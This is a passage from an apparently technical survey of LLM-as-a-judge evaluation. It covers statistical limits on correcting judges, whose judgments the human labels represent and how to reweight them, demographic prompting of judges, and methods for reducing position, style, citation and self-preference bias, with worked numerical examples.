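Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge is wrong about 10 of the 100. In the best case, the judge marks all 10 wrong answers as wrong, along with 10 right ones. Even then, half the answers it marks as wrong are right, and the factor is 1.8. If it also marked some wrong answers as right, the factor would be lower.

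Experiments with leading 2024 models were consistent with the theorem. On MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions, the factor stayed below 2 except when strong judges evaluated the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor was below 2 for all six models.

The theorem leaves several ways to do better. Checking an answer may be easier than producing it, or the judge may have a worked solution to compare it with. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor is 4. A judge that reports a probability provides more information than one that only marks answers as pass or fail. When Llama 3.1 405B reported probabilities, the factor rose slightly above 2 for a model five points less accurate, but stayed below 2 for a stronger one.

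For essays or job applications, the limit matters most when nearly all pass or nearly all fail. If half the essays are good, even a mediocre judge agrees with the raters more than half the time, so the theorem's condition doesn't hold. In that case, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 would give a factor of 5.3.

A high rate of agreement does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. If raters consider 90% of essays good, a judge that passes a random 90% of them will agree with the raters 82% of the time and have exactly the right average, but its verdicts will contain no information about which essays are good. An evaluator would need human labels to find out that the average is right, and those labels would be enough to estimate the pass rate without the judge.

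Jain and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested 14 judges of feedback on school programs, and their results come close to this. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, a judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would make an estimate from 200 random labels about as precise as one from 212 labels without a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro would raise this only to about 213, because its higher specificity came with a lower sensitivity.

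The Rogan–Gladen correction would give a margin of error of about 15 points, compared with 4 for the human labels alone. Only about 15 of the 200 labelled comments would be invalid, too few to estimate specificity well, and the first judge's J is only 0.21. Combining the judges' votes cannot fully solve the problem either, because more than a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14.

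The Singapore team therefore estimated the success rates of 14 feedback-writing models and the error rates of the 14 judges together. It had human labels for six of the writing models and used them to anchor the estimates. With labels for only five of these models, the estimate for the sixth was off by 1.2 points on average.

This result is less impressive than it looks because five of the six models had true success rates between 92.8% and 95.4%. Predicting each model's rate as the average of the other five would have been off by 2.3 points on average. Adding the 14 judges to some 5,000 human labels therefore improved the estimate by about one point. The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model, which was not true in Fiedler's biology example. Testing this assumption on a new model that makes unfamiliar mistakes would require human labels for that model.

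## Whose judgments the human labels record

The corrections in the previous section move a judge's average towards the human labels. When a question has a correct answer, it hardly matters which competent raters supply those labels. But there is no correct answer to whether a comment is offensive, an email is polite or one chatbot reply is nicer than another, so the labels depend on who the raters are. Calibrating a judge against an unsuitable group gives a precise estimate of the wrong people's judgments.

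### Majority labels and disagreement

Suppose two groups of raters label the same email.

| | Polite | Neutral | Rude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group X | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Group Y | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Equal mix of both | 30% | 40% | 30% |

"Neutral" is the most common label in the mixed pool but not in either group. A judge that answers "neutral" matches the pooled label, although 60% of each group would choose a different label. With only two possible labels, the pooled majority always matches at least one group's majority, though possibly only the largest group's.

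Averages can also hide disagreement. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example in which four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment was, from 1 to 5. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the women disagreed with each other more than the men did.

Most labelling projects collect only three to five ratings per item, which is too few to see such patterns. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans for the part of the data set called DICES-350, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age group and race. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered 16 safety questions about each conversation, and a single "yes" counted as a verdict of unsafe.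 The published data list every rater's answers separately, so other researchers can compare groups or combine the labels in their own way.

The company's safety experts labelled the same conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. A judge that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would agree with the crowd's majority only 66% of the time. The experts may recognise dangers that other people miss, but the crowd is probably more like the people who use chatbots.

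Aroyo's team treats such disagreement as information about the raters and the conversations, and deliberately avoids calling it bias. Some disagreement does come from carelessness, and the team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. It would be a mistake to remove people for often disagreeing with the majority, because that would delete the minority views the data set is meant to record. Asking raters to label a few items twice would help to distinguish sincere disagreement from carelessness, because a sincere opinion should be more stable than a careless answer.

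### Checking and reweighting a pool of raters

The check below follows the recommendations in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025), plus a test for differences between groups:

1. Choose traits that affect both who takes up rating work and how people rate.
2. Ask the raters about these traits, and find the same figures for the target population in a census or a good survey.
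3. Compare the two sets of figures.
4. Have the groups rate the same texts, or randomly assigned ones, and test whether their ratings differ.
5. If the pool is skewed and the groups differ, reweight the ratings or recruit more people.

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 ratings, 800 from group X and 200 from group Y. Raters in X call 30% of texts offensive and raters in Y call 60% offensive. The raw rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. If the groups are equally large in the target population, the rate should be 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%.

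To get this result from the individual ratings, the evaluator gives each one a weight:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the ratings

Ratings from X get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and ratings from Y get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted rate now depends heavily on only 200 ratings, which makes it less precise. A standard approximation for the effective number of ratings is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640

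The 95% margin of error is therefore about 3.9 points, compared with 3.1 for 1,000 ratings from a pool with the right mix. If enough people from Y were available, collecting 500 ratings from each group would have kept the margin at 3.1 points without requiring more ratings.

This calculation assumes that every rating comes from a different person. If 20 people gave 50 ratings each, group Y would have four people. Even a correlation of 0.1 between ratings by the same person would divide the effective number by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, leaving about 110.

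Weights also can't correct for differences within a group. If the members of Y who do online rating work are younger or less easily offended than the rest of Y, counting them 2.5 times only gives their opinions more influence.

Reweighting works better for an overall rate than for the label of a single text. With five raters drawn from this pool, about a third of texts (0.8⁵ = 33%) would have no rater from Y, so there would be nothing to reweight. Majority voting worsens the problem. If 30% of X and 60% of Y find a text offensive, a panel of five from the mixed pool would label it offensive only 25% of the time, compared with 68% for a panel of five from Y.

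The same problem affects models trained on the labels. In the PAIR experiments, models that detect offensive language did worse when an unrepresentative pool had labelled their training data. Repeating some of the labels so that the mix matched the population improved the models' predicted probabilities without new ratings. The benefit was harder to assess for hate speech, which was rare in the data.

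### How rankings change with the raters

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) measured how much the choice of raters affects a ranking of chatbots. For their HUMAINE project, they recruited 23,404 people in the US and the UK and divided them into 22 overlapping strata by country and by age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, from a set of 28, for at least three turns. They then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four narrower criteria.

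The team's statistical model gives each chatbot a general skill θ and an adjustment u, which is the sum of separate adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. For a particular rater, chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B is

η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

and the chance that A wins is

e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where ν sets how common ties are. Suppose ν is 0.2. If η is 0.3 for a young rater, A wins 59% of the time and B 32%. If η is −0.1 for an older rater, A wins 41% of the time and B 50%. For the overall ranking, the team averages the adjustments using census shares, which is the same idea as the reweighting from 36% to 45%.

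Model rankings varied most with the raters' age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but among people aged 55 and over it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first among the older group in both countries and first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models.

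Many of the lower-ranked models were too close together to separate, so chance may explain part of the 1.3-place shift for ethnicity. Chance is a less likely explanation for the shift by age, which is about twice as large and is based on just as much data. The statistical model adds up the effects of age, ethnicity and politics, so it would miss a preference found only among, say, older Black conservatives. All three researchers work at Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that representative samples matter.

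The ratings were much less informative about safety. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when raters picked an overall winner. When people choose their own topics, few conversations test whether a model is safe, so even a perfectly representative pool of raters would have had little to judge.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, cover more of the world with fewer people. PRISM links 8,011 conversations with 21 models to detailed profiles of 1,500 participants, who were born in 75 countries. Participants rated the replies on a scale from 1 to 100. It includes samples meant to match the US and UK censuses, though as a whole it still skews white, Western and educated, and everyone in it speaks English. (Researchers have also used PRISM to train a reward model under a fairness constraint, which a later section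 covers.)

Model rankings in PRISM varied with the participants' region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. Rankings also varied between random samples of 100 people, so some of these shifts may be noise.

Kirk's team then simulated panels that choose one model for everybody. Panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the American sample slightly better overall than representative panels' choices did, but suited non-white people less well. A higher average can therefore come at a minority's expense. Participants preferred even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when they saw it alongside three others.

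### Whose judgments a model reproduces by default

A language model's ratings can be closer to one demographic group's than another's. In September 2026, Occhipinti and colleagues reported testing this on 23 open-weight models from five families. The models rated the politeness of 3,718 emails, the intimacy of 1,992 tweets and the offensiveness of 1,500 Reddit comments, all on five-point scales. People of known gender, age, race and education had already rated the same texts, with about six ratings per text.

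The researchers recorded the probability that a model assigned to each of the five ratings. They compared these probabilities with a group's actual ratings using the earth mover's distance. This measure treats the two distributions as piles of earth and finds the least work needed to turn one into the other, where moving all the earth by one point on the scale counts as 1. With Pₖ and Qₖ as the model's and the group's shares of ratings at k or below,

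distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

score = 1 − distance/4

A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the two sides are at opposite ends of the scale. The table applies this score to the comment that four men and four women rated, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Score against men | Score against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | | |
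| Women's ratings | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | | |
| Judge, no profile | 0 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Judge told it is a man | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.91 | |
| Judge told it is a woman | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | | 0.67 |

For the judge that was told it is a man, the four differences are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01. They add up to 0.35, which gives a score of 0.91.

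When given no profile, most models were closer to white raters than to Black or Asian ones. The average gap between white and Black raters was 0.089 for base models, which have learned only to continue text, and 0.047 (about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale) for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Gender made almost no difference, but across the three tasks together, every model was closest to raters with a college degree.

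These gaps are partly due to the small number of raters in some groups. If only one or two Black raters saw a text, their ratings fall on at most two values, and any judge would have trouble matching that distribution. When the researchers equalised the number of raters, the gaps shrank, though the order of the groups mostly stayed the same. The closeness to college graduates also depends on the task. On offensiveness, 9 of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with no more than a high-school education.

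Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, found a similar pattern in judgments of what is reasonable in legal settings. They asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models' answers were slightly more like those of white, male, older and more educated people. They also varied much less than people's answers, and on some questions they were far from those of people in general. The median model considered 90 days a reasonable time for the government to detain an immigrant before removal, while the median person said 10 days.

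### Asking a judge to answer as someone else

An evaluator who has few raters from some group might try sociodemographic prompting, telling the judge to answer as a person of a stated age, race, gender or education would. In Occhipinti's experiment, the researchers put a line such as "you are Black" or "you are 35 to 39 years old" before the question, then measured whether the judge's score against that group's labels went up or down.

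For base models, a profile raised the average score in 10 of 11 cases. Of the 12 instruction-tuned models, the kind people use as judges, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two. The average effect on these models was roughly zero, but profiles moved their judgments closer to those of white people and men and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women.

The harm was mostly in judgments of offensiveness. Telling a judge that it was Black lowered its score against Black raters by 0.074, and telling it that it was a Black woman lowered its score against Black women by 0.087, about a third of a point on the five-point scale. Larger models matched people better in general but were no better at using a profile.

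The next table, which helps to explain the harm, shows how far each group's average offensiveness rating actually differed from the average of all raters, and how far the matching profile moved the instruction-tuned judges. The figures are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.25 is one step on the five-point scale.

| Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
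| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as offensive as everyone else did, but the judges behaved as if women were more easily offended. This supports the researchers' conclusion that a profile evokes a stereotype of the group.

The result for Black raters is less clear. The profile moved the judges' average rating in the right direction but too far, by 0.080 instead of 0.052. Across models and profiles, the more a profile raised the offensiveness ratings, the more it worsened the score (a correlation of −0.93), which suggests that the instruction-tuned judges were already rating comments as too offensive. If an evaluator corrected this general error first, the profile might help, because the average would then be off by 0.028 with the profile, compared with 0.052 without it.

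Politeness shows the same effect in reverse. The judges initially rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), and profiles tended to raise the judges' ratings, so most groups' scores improved. But only 5 of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. An evaluator looking only at the improved scores could wrongly conclude that the judges had learned each group's perspective.

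The division between majority and minority groups isn't entirely consistent. Profiles also moved the instruction-tuned judges' judgments away from those of people with graduate degrees and towards those of people with only a high-school education.

The wording of the profile also matters, but studies have found different effects. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, tested nine ways of describing a person to five models. Using an interview format, or a name such as "Ms. Hernandez" instead of an explicit label, reduced stereotyping and brought answers to opinion surveys closer to those of real people. Occhipinti's team also tried an interview format, and it made the instruction-tuned judges worse for all 16 groups. The tasks were different, so a format that works for opinion surveys may not work for rating texts. An evaluator needs real ratings from the group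 to check whether it does.

Some studies test how demographics affect a model's ratings without comparing those ratings with human ones. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the safety of prompts that came with demographic profiles. The ratings changed little with the profile, which they took as evidence that the evaluation is demographically robust. But if real groups disagree about what is safe, a model that ignores the profile fails to reproduce their views. Without human ratings, low sensitivity to demographics could be either good or bad.

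### Whether demographics are the right traits

A more basic objection is that demographics are of very little help in predicting how a particular person will rate a text. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) assembled 147,297 labels from 2,614 people on five tasks, a collection that Occhipinti's team later used. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict the label a particular rater would give, and varied the information it received about the rater.

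When the model had been given other labels from the same raters, adding their age, gender, race and education to its input improved its predictions a little. Adding only an ID number for each rater improved them much more, and including the demographics as well gave no further benefit. For raters whose labels the model had not been given, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

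The small improvement for familiar raters came mainly from people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, while people with common combinations showed no consistent gain. The model was apparently using a unique combination as a substitute for the ID number, so the improvement had little to do with demographics. However, Orlikowski's team cites a 2023 experiment by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographics helped and ID numbers did not.

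This objection is strong against using a profile to simulate a person, but weaker against reweighting. Suppose 35% of group X and 45% of group Y find a comment offensive. The best guess about any individual is "not offensive", whichever group the person belongs to, so knowing the group doesn't make the guess more accurate. But the overall rate depends on how many people come from each group, so a skewed pool gives the wrong rate.

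The objection does suggest that evaluators may be weighting by the wrong traits. If attitudes affect ratings more than age or race does, a pool that matches the census perfectly could still give unrepresentative ratings because its raters have unusual attitudes. Three alternatives are meant to avoid this problem.

The first is to model individuals. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,200 preference judgments from 32 trained raters, who also explained their choices while watching a replay of their work. The researchers gave a judge up to eight of a rater's past decisions and asked it to predict new ones. With the explanations included, the judge was up to 9.9 percentage points more accurate than one given no information about the rater. That figure is the best result from many combinations of models and settings, so the typical gain was smaller. The method also needs labels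 from each person it imitates, so it can't supply the views of people who haven't been asked.

Another option is to ask raters about their values. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work by Sorensen and colleagues (2025) in which a person's values predicted ratings better than demographics did. But people's general statements may not predict their particular ratings well. In PRISM, what people said they wanted from a chatbot was only weakly related to how they rated real conversations.

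The simplest alternative is to report each group's verdict separately. In the example with 1,000 ratings, an evaluator can report 30% for X and 60% for Y next to any combined figure. Readers can then see the disagreement and apply their own weights.

### Choosing the target population

Reporting separate verdicts doesn't help a platform that has to decide whether to remove a comment. It needs one rule, and therefore has to decide whose opinion counts. The same 1,000 ratings give very different rates depending on this choice:

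| Target population | Share of texts that are offensive |
|---|---|
| A country where 10% of people belong to Y | 33% |
| Both groups counted equally | 45% |
| Group Y only | 60% |

Statistics can't determine which row is right. National weights make sense for estimating what the public thinks. If the texts are insults aimed at group Y, there is a good case for asking mainly members of Y, who bear the harm and may recognise insults that others miss. A company might prefer weights that match its own users, but these would leave out people who stopped using the product because of how they were treated.

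Raters are often drawn from whichever population is convenient. HUMAINE covers only the US and the UK, partly because of its budget and partly because the census data it needed were available there. Whoever pays for the labels usually chooses the population too, so an evaluator should state the choice and show how much the result changes with another reasonable population.

### Small groups and privacy

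Ratings can also differ within groups. Young Black women may rate differently from both young women and Black people in general, but dividing a pool by several traits leaves very few people in each cell. Occhipinti's study had 971 raters and 2 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 144 possible combinations of gender, age, race and education, or fewer than seven raters per combination on average. The researchers therefore used at most two traits at a time. They also dropped Hispanic and non-binary raters because there were too few, so the study can't show how well judges represent either group.

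*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) uses a larger set of safety ratings, in which 10 of the raters are Indigenous. If six of 10 people call a conversation unsafe, the 95% margin of error is about 30 points. Having the same 10 people rate more conversations would hardly help.

That study uses multilevel models, which make such estimates more stable by drawing on data from other groups. If a small cell has a rate of 60% and the broader groups it belongs to suggest 40%, the model might report 50%. This usually reduces the average error over many cells. But the smaller a cell is, the more its estimate moves towards the rate of the broader groups, so a small group with unusual views will look more typical than it is. The only real solution is to recruit more people from that group.

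More detailed profiles also make raters easier to identify. Orlikowski's result shows that a combination of four ordinary traits can single out one rater in a pool. Someone who knows that a colleague took part, and knows the colleague's age, race and education, might find that person's opinions on abortion or religion in the published data. PRISM carries a further risk because it includes people's own descriptions of their values and whole conversations on sensitive subjects. Kirk's team replaced names with codes, checked the text for personal details and prohibited attempts to identify participants, but acknowledges that risks remain.

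Aroyo's team asked for consent before collecting demographics and let raters decline any question. Raters who decline are harder to weight, and if they differ from those who answer, the weighted result will be inaccurate. Publishing broader categories, or only totals for groups above a minimum size, protects raters better but hides the small groups again. An evaluator can keep the detailed records private and let approved researchers analyze them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whose judgments the labels record.

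## Correcting a judge's verdicts without retraining it

A university that has corrected its average pass rate still has to tell each student whether they passed, and some of the judge's verdicts are wrong. An evaluator can improve individual verdicts by changing the judge's input and instructions, or by using human labels to adjust the verdicts afterwards. If the judge is an open-weight model, the evaluator can also edit the model's internal calculations while it runs.

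### Judging in both orders

The usual correction for position bias is to run every comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. An answer that wins both times wins the comparison, and if the verdicts disagree, the evaluator records a tie.

Counting a win only when the judge picks the same answer in both orders makes the remaining verdicts more reliable but leaves fewer of them. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and a judge picks it 80% of the time in either order, with the two verdicts independent. The judge will be right both times in 64% of pairs, wrong both times in 4%, and inconsistent in 32%. Of the pairs that still have a winner, 94% have the right one, but the share of all pairs judged correctly drops from 80% to 64%.

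When computing a win rate over many pairs, the evaluator can count each tie as half a win, which brings the expected score back to exactly 80%. The loss matters when someone needs a decision on each pair.

Wang and colleagues (2024) instead average the judge's confidence over the two orders, a method used as one of the baselines in *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge*. If the judge's confidence in answer A is 0.75 when A comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, the average is 0.65 and A wins. A constant bonus of 0.10 for first place cancels out, and the evaluator still gets a verdict. This works only if the judge's confidence is informative, which it wasn't in the British marking study.

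### Hiding identities

Most comparisons of chatbots hide which model wrote each answer. Hiding the names does not remove family bias, since a judge may favour familiar text even without a label. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Koo and colleagues in which large models favoured their own answers less when they saw the models' real names, while small models favoured theirs more.

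Removing people's names leaves other clues to their race. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added one line to anonymous CVs saying that the candidate belonged to a university's alumni network. The universities were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same two cities and have mostly white students. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, even though the prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. An employer could delete the university as well, but it is often relevant to the job.

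### A comparison of nine set-ups

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik, an independent researcher, compared an uncorrected baseline with eight other set-ups on five judges. The eight include judging in both orders, scoring five criteria on a rubric, reasoning step by step before the verdict, and a combination of all three.

The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label. The first figure in each cell is for 400 ordinary comparisons from MT-Bench. The second is for about 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially attractive.

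| Judge | No correction | Both orders | Step-by-step reasoning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5 / 80.0 | 68.2 / 78.5 | 65.5 / 83.0 | 71.0 / 81.0 |

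On MT-Bench, three gains are significant after Holm's correction for 20 comparisons: those from the combination for Claude and for Gemini Flash, and from step-by-step reasoning for Claude. The paper reports two significant gains in some places and three in others, but its p-values support three. Gemini Flash with the combination scored highest, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost, but 400 pairs are too few to distinguish a score of 71.0% from one of 69.5%.

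On LLMBar, judging each pair in both orders lowered every judge's score by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so every tie counts as an error. In MT-Bench, a tie can be correct because the human raters declared some ties.

Better reasoning reduces the number of ties. When Claude only judged the MT-Bench pairs in both orders, 32.8% of the results were ties, compared with 12.5% for the combination. Step-by-step reasoning in a single order is the safest choice in the table because it never lowered a score.

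Soumik also measured bias on pairs in which neither answer was better. The signed score for position was at most 0.04 for every judge. The score for style was 0.76 for Gemini Pro, 0.72 for Gemini Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

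The position score probably understates position bias, because both texts in each position pair were identical and a judge could notice this and call a tie. Order evidently mattered more when the answers differed, since swapping them produced so many extra ties.

The combination hardly changed style bias. Claude's style score rose from 0.68 to 0.73, while its agreement with humans rose by 11.5 points. Higher agreement with human raters is therefore weak evidence that any particular bias has gone. Step-by-step reasoning alone reduced the style score to 0.49. A more direct remedy for style bias is to convert all answers to plain text before the judge sees them, unless the evaluator also wants to measure presentation.

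### Bias warnings and a second look

An evaluator can also tell the judge about a bias. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B. A bias warning describes the bias before the judge gives its verdict. In self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, analyses whether the bias influenced it, and then decides again. They covered seven biases, with 500 items for each.

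Self-debiasing improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias. The largest gain was in the length bias test, where Gemma's accuracy rose from 76.4% to 91.6%. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, whose verdicts became slightly less consistent when the order changed. Yin's team also describes the improvements from warnings as consistent, but in its results 13 scores improved, one was unchanged and seven declined, all by less than two points.

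Warnings worked better than self-debiasing against false authority, where the wrong answer cites an invented study. Claude's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6% with a warning and to 84.4% with self-debiasing. In the second pass, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim was false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Telling Claude that the verdict came from another model changed its accuracy by less than one point on every bias, so favouring its own verdict does not explain this error.

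Evaluators don't always know which bias to name. When the prompt asked Claude about "any systematic bias", its average score over the seven tests rose by 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 when the prompt named the right bias.

These gains may partly come from a design flaw that JudgeBiasBench also has. In every test except the one for position, the suspect feature belonged to the wrong answer, so a judge warned about citations can also infer which answer to reject. The study also lacks a condition in which the judge reconsiders its verdict without mention of bias, so some of the benefit of self-debiasing may come from the extra reasoning.

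### A separate bias detector

The critic can also be a different model. Yang, Bao and colleagues trained one, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (NeurIPS 2025). They gave judges a normal and a biased version of each item, and called a verdict biased if it was right on the normal version but wrong on the biased one. A larger model then wrote an analysis of each verdict, and the team kept the analyses that reached the right conclusion. They used about 1,670 of these to train detectors of four sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

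In use, the process has four steps:

1. The judge gives a verdict.
2. The detector reads the item and the verdict, writes an analysis and labels the verdict as biased or unbiased.
3. If the label is "biased", the judge reads the analysis and decides again.
4. The cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or reaches a set limit.

Most of the accuracy gain comes from the written analysis. In the length test, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 71.6% to 76.4% with only the label, and to 91.2% with the analysis. The judge may ignore the detector, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 often did.

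Across eight judges, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy by 37.2 points in the length test, 9.9 in a test of false majority opinions and 8.5 in a test of emotional tone. The length test was extreme, however, because the right answer was a bare number of about two tokens and the wrong one was a worked solution of about 139. On versions of JudgeBench and LLMBar, the same detector improved average accuracy by only 1 or 2 points, while the 14-billion-parameter detector improved it by 5 to 11.

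Yang and colleagues checked whether their detector had merely learned that short answers are right. They built a test in which the longer answer was always correct. A detector trained only on the labels got every item wrong, while one trained on the written analyses stayed accurate.

The detector transfers less well to other judges and biases. When Yin and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter version with their three newer judges, accuracy fell in five of nine cases involving biases absent from the detector's training. All three judges also became less consistent when the order of the answers changed, even though the training had covered position bias. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. Evaluators should test a ready-made detector with the judge that will use it before adopting it.

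### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

Another common protocol is to have a panel of judges vote. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors, the majority is right 90% of the time. But judges often make the same errors. We can write judge k's score for a text as

sₖ = q + c + eₖ

where q is the text's true quality, c is a bias that all the judges share, and eₖ is the judge's own error. With many judges, the individual errors average out and leave q + c. The difference between two judges' scores is eⱼ − eₖ, from which c has disappeared. Comparing the judges with each other therefore gives no information about c, however many there are.

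Combining different judges helps only when their biases differ. A panel of the four judges that strongly favoured formatted answers in Soumik's study could agree almost perfectly and still be wrong about formatting. On pairs where one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama had a length score of +0.44 and Claude had −0.12, so their biases would partly cancel.

Zhang and colleagues used agreement as a training signal in UDA (Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment). Ten models answered 500 prompts and judged one another's answers. Each judge's verdicts produce a set of Elo ratings, the system used in chess. After model A meets model B, A's rating changes by

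K × (r − p)

where r is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, p is A's chance of winning according to the current ratings, and K sets the size of the step. UDA adds a small neural network that chooses K for each comparison and can replace r with a value between 0 and 1. The network sees how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer, so it can reduce the influence of comparisons in which self-preference is likely. It learns, without any human labels, to move every judge's ratings towards the average of all ten.

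On 100 new prompts, UDA reduced the spread between judges by 63% and raised the average correlation of their ratings with human ratings from 0.65 to 0.81. But averaging the ten judges' original ratings gave a correlation of 0.89. An evaluator who already has all ten sets would do better to average them, so UDA is more useful for improving a single judge.

One of the team's experiments shows that agreement between judges can be misleading. When the network lacked the information about the judge's own answer, it made the judges agree even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, lower than with no correction.

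Zhang's team also gives a simplified proof that moving towards the consensus reduces bias. If each judge's error moves part of the way to the average error,

new error = α × old error + (1 − α) × average error

then the total size of the errors cannot increase. However, the average error stays exactly where it was. If all ten judges overrate a model by 50 points, the average error is 50 and the correction changes nothing. The researchers acknowledge this limit and warn that UDA could reinforce a majority's bias. Finding such a bias takes human labels or items with a known answer.

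### How debiasing can erase real differences

Recording a tie whenever two verdicts disagree throws away some correct verdicts. Strict instructions can also do this, even when the judge gives only one verdict. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied judges that favour answers with source titles, citation markers and similar displays of evidence. When they added these to one of two otherwise equivalent answers, GPT-5.5 picked the decorated answer 85.8% of the time on one set of questions, compared with 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash.

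The team then tried five prompts, from a plain request for a preference to a strict one that told the judge to ignore citations and required ties. The stricter prompts suppressed the preference for citations, and the judges still distinguished right answers from wrong ones with at least 93% accuracy. An evaluator who ran only these two checks would think the correction had worked.

The strictest prompt made GPT-5.5 and Claude less accurate on 100 pairs in which both final answers were correct but one had better support. The plain answer gave the full chain of evidence, while the one with citations left out or weakened a necessary step. Two people independently labelled the plain answer as better in 91 of the pairs. Both models picked it every time with the least restrictive prompt. With the strictest, GPT-5.5 picked it 2% of the time and Claude 11%, and nearly all the other verdicts were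 ties.

The strictest prompt was a deliberate stress test, and a judge told to call ties will call more of them. But even a more ordinary instruction to put correctness first also reduced how often the judges chose the better answer, to 71.5% for Claude and 79.0% for DeepSeek.

A tie is the right verdict when two answers are equivalent, and a reasonable one when people can't tell which is better either. An evaluator who adds an instruction against a bias should therefore test it on three kinds of pairs: two equivalent answers, a right answer and a wrong one, and two answers that people have confirmed differ moderately in quality.

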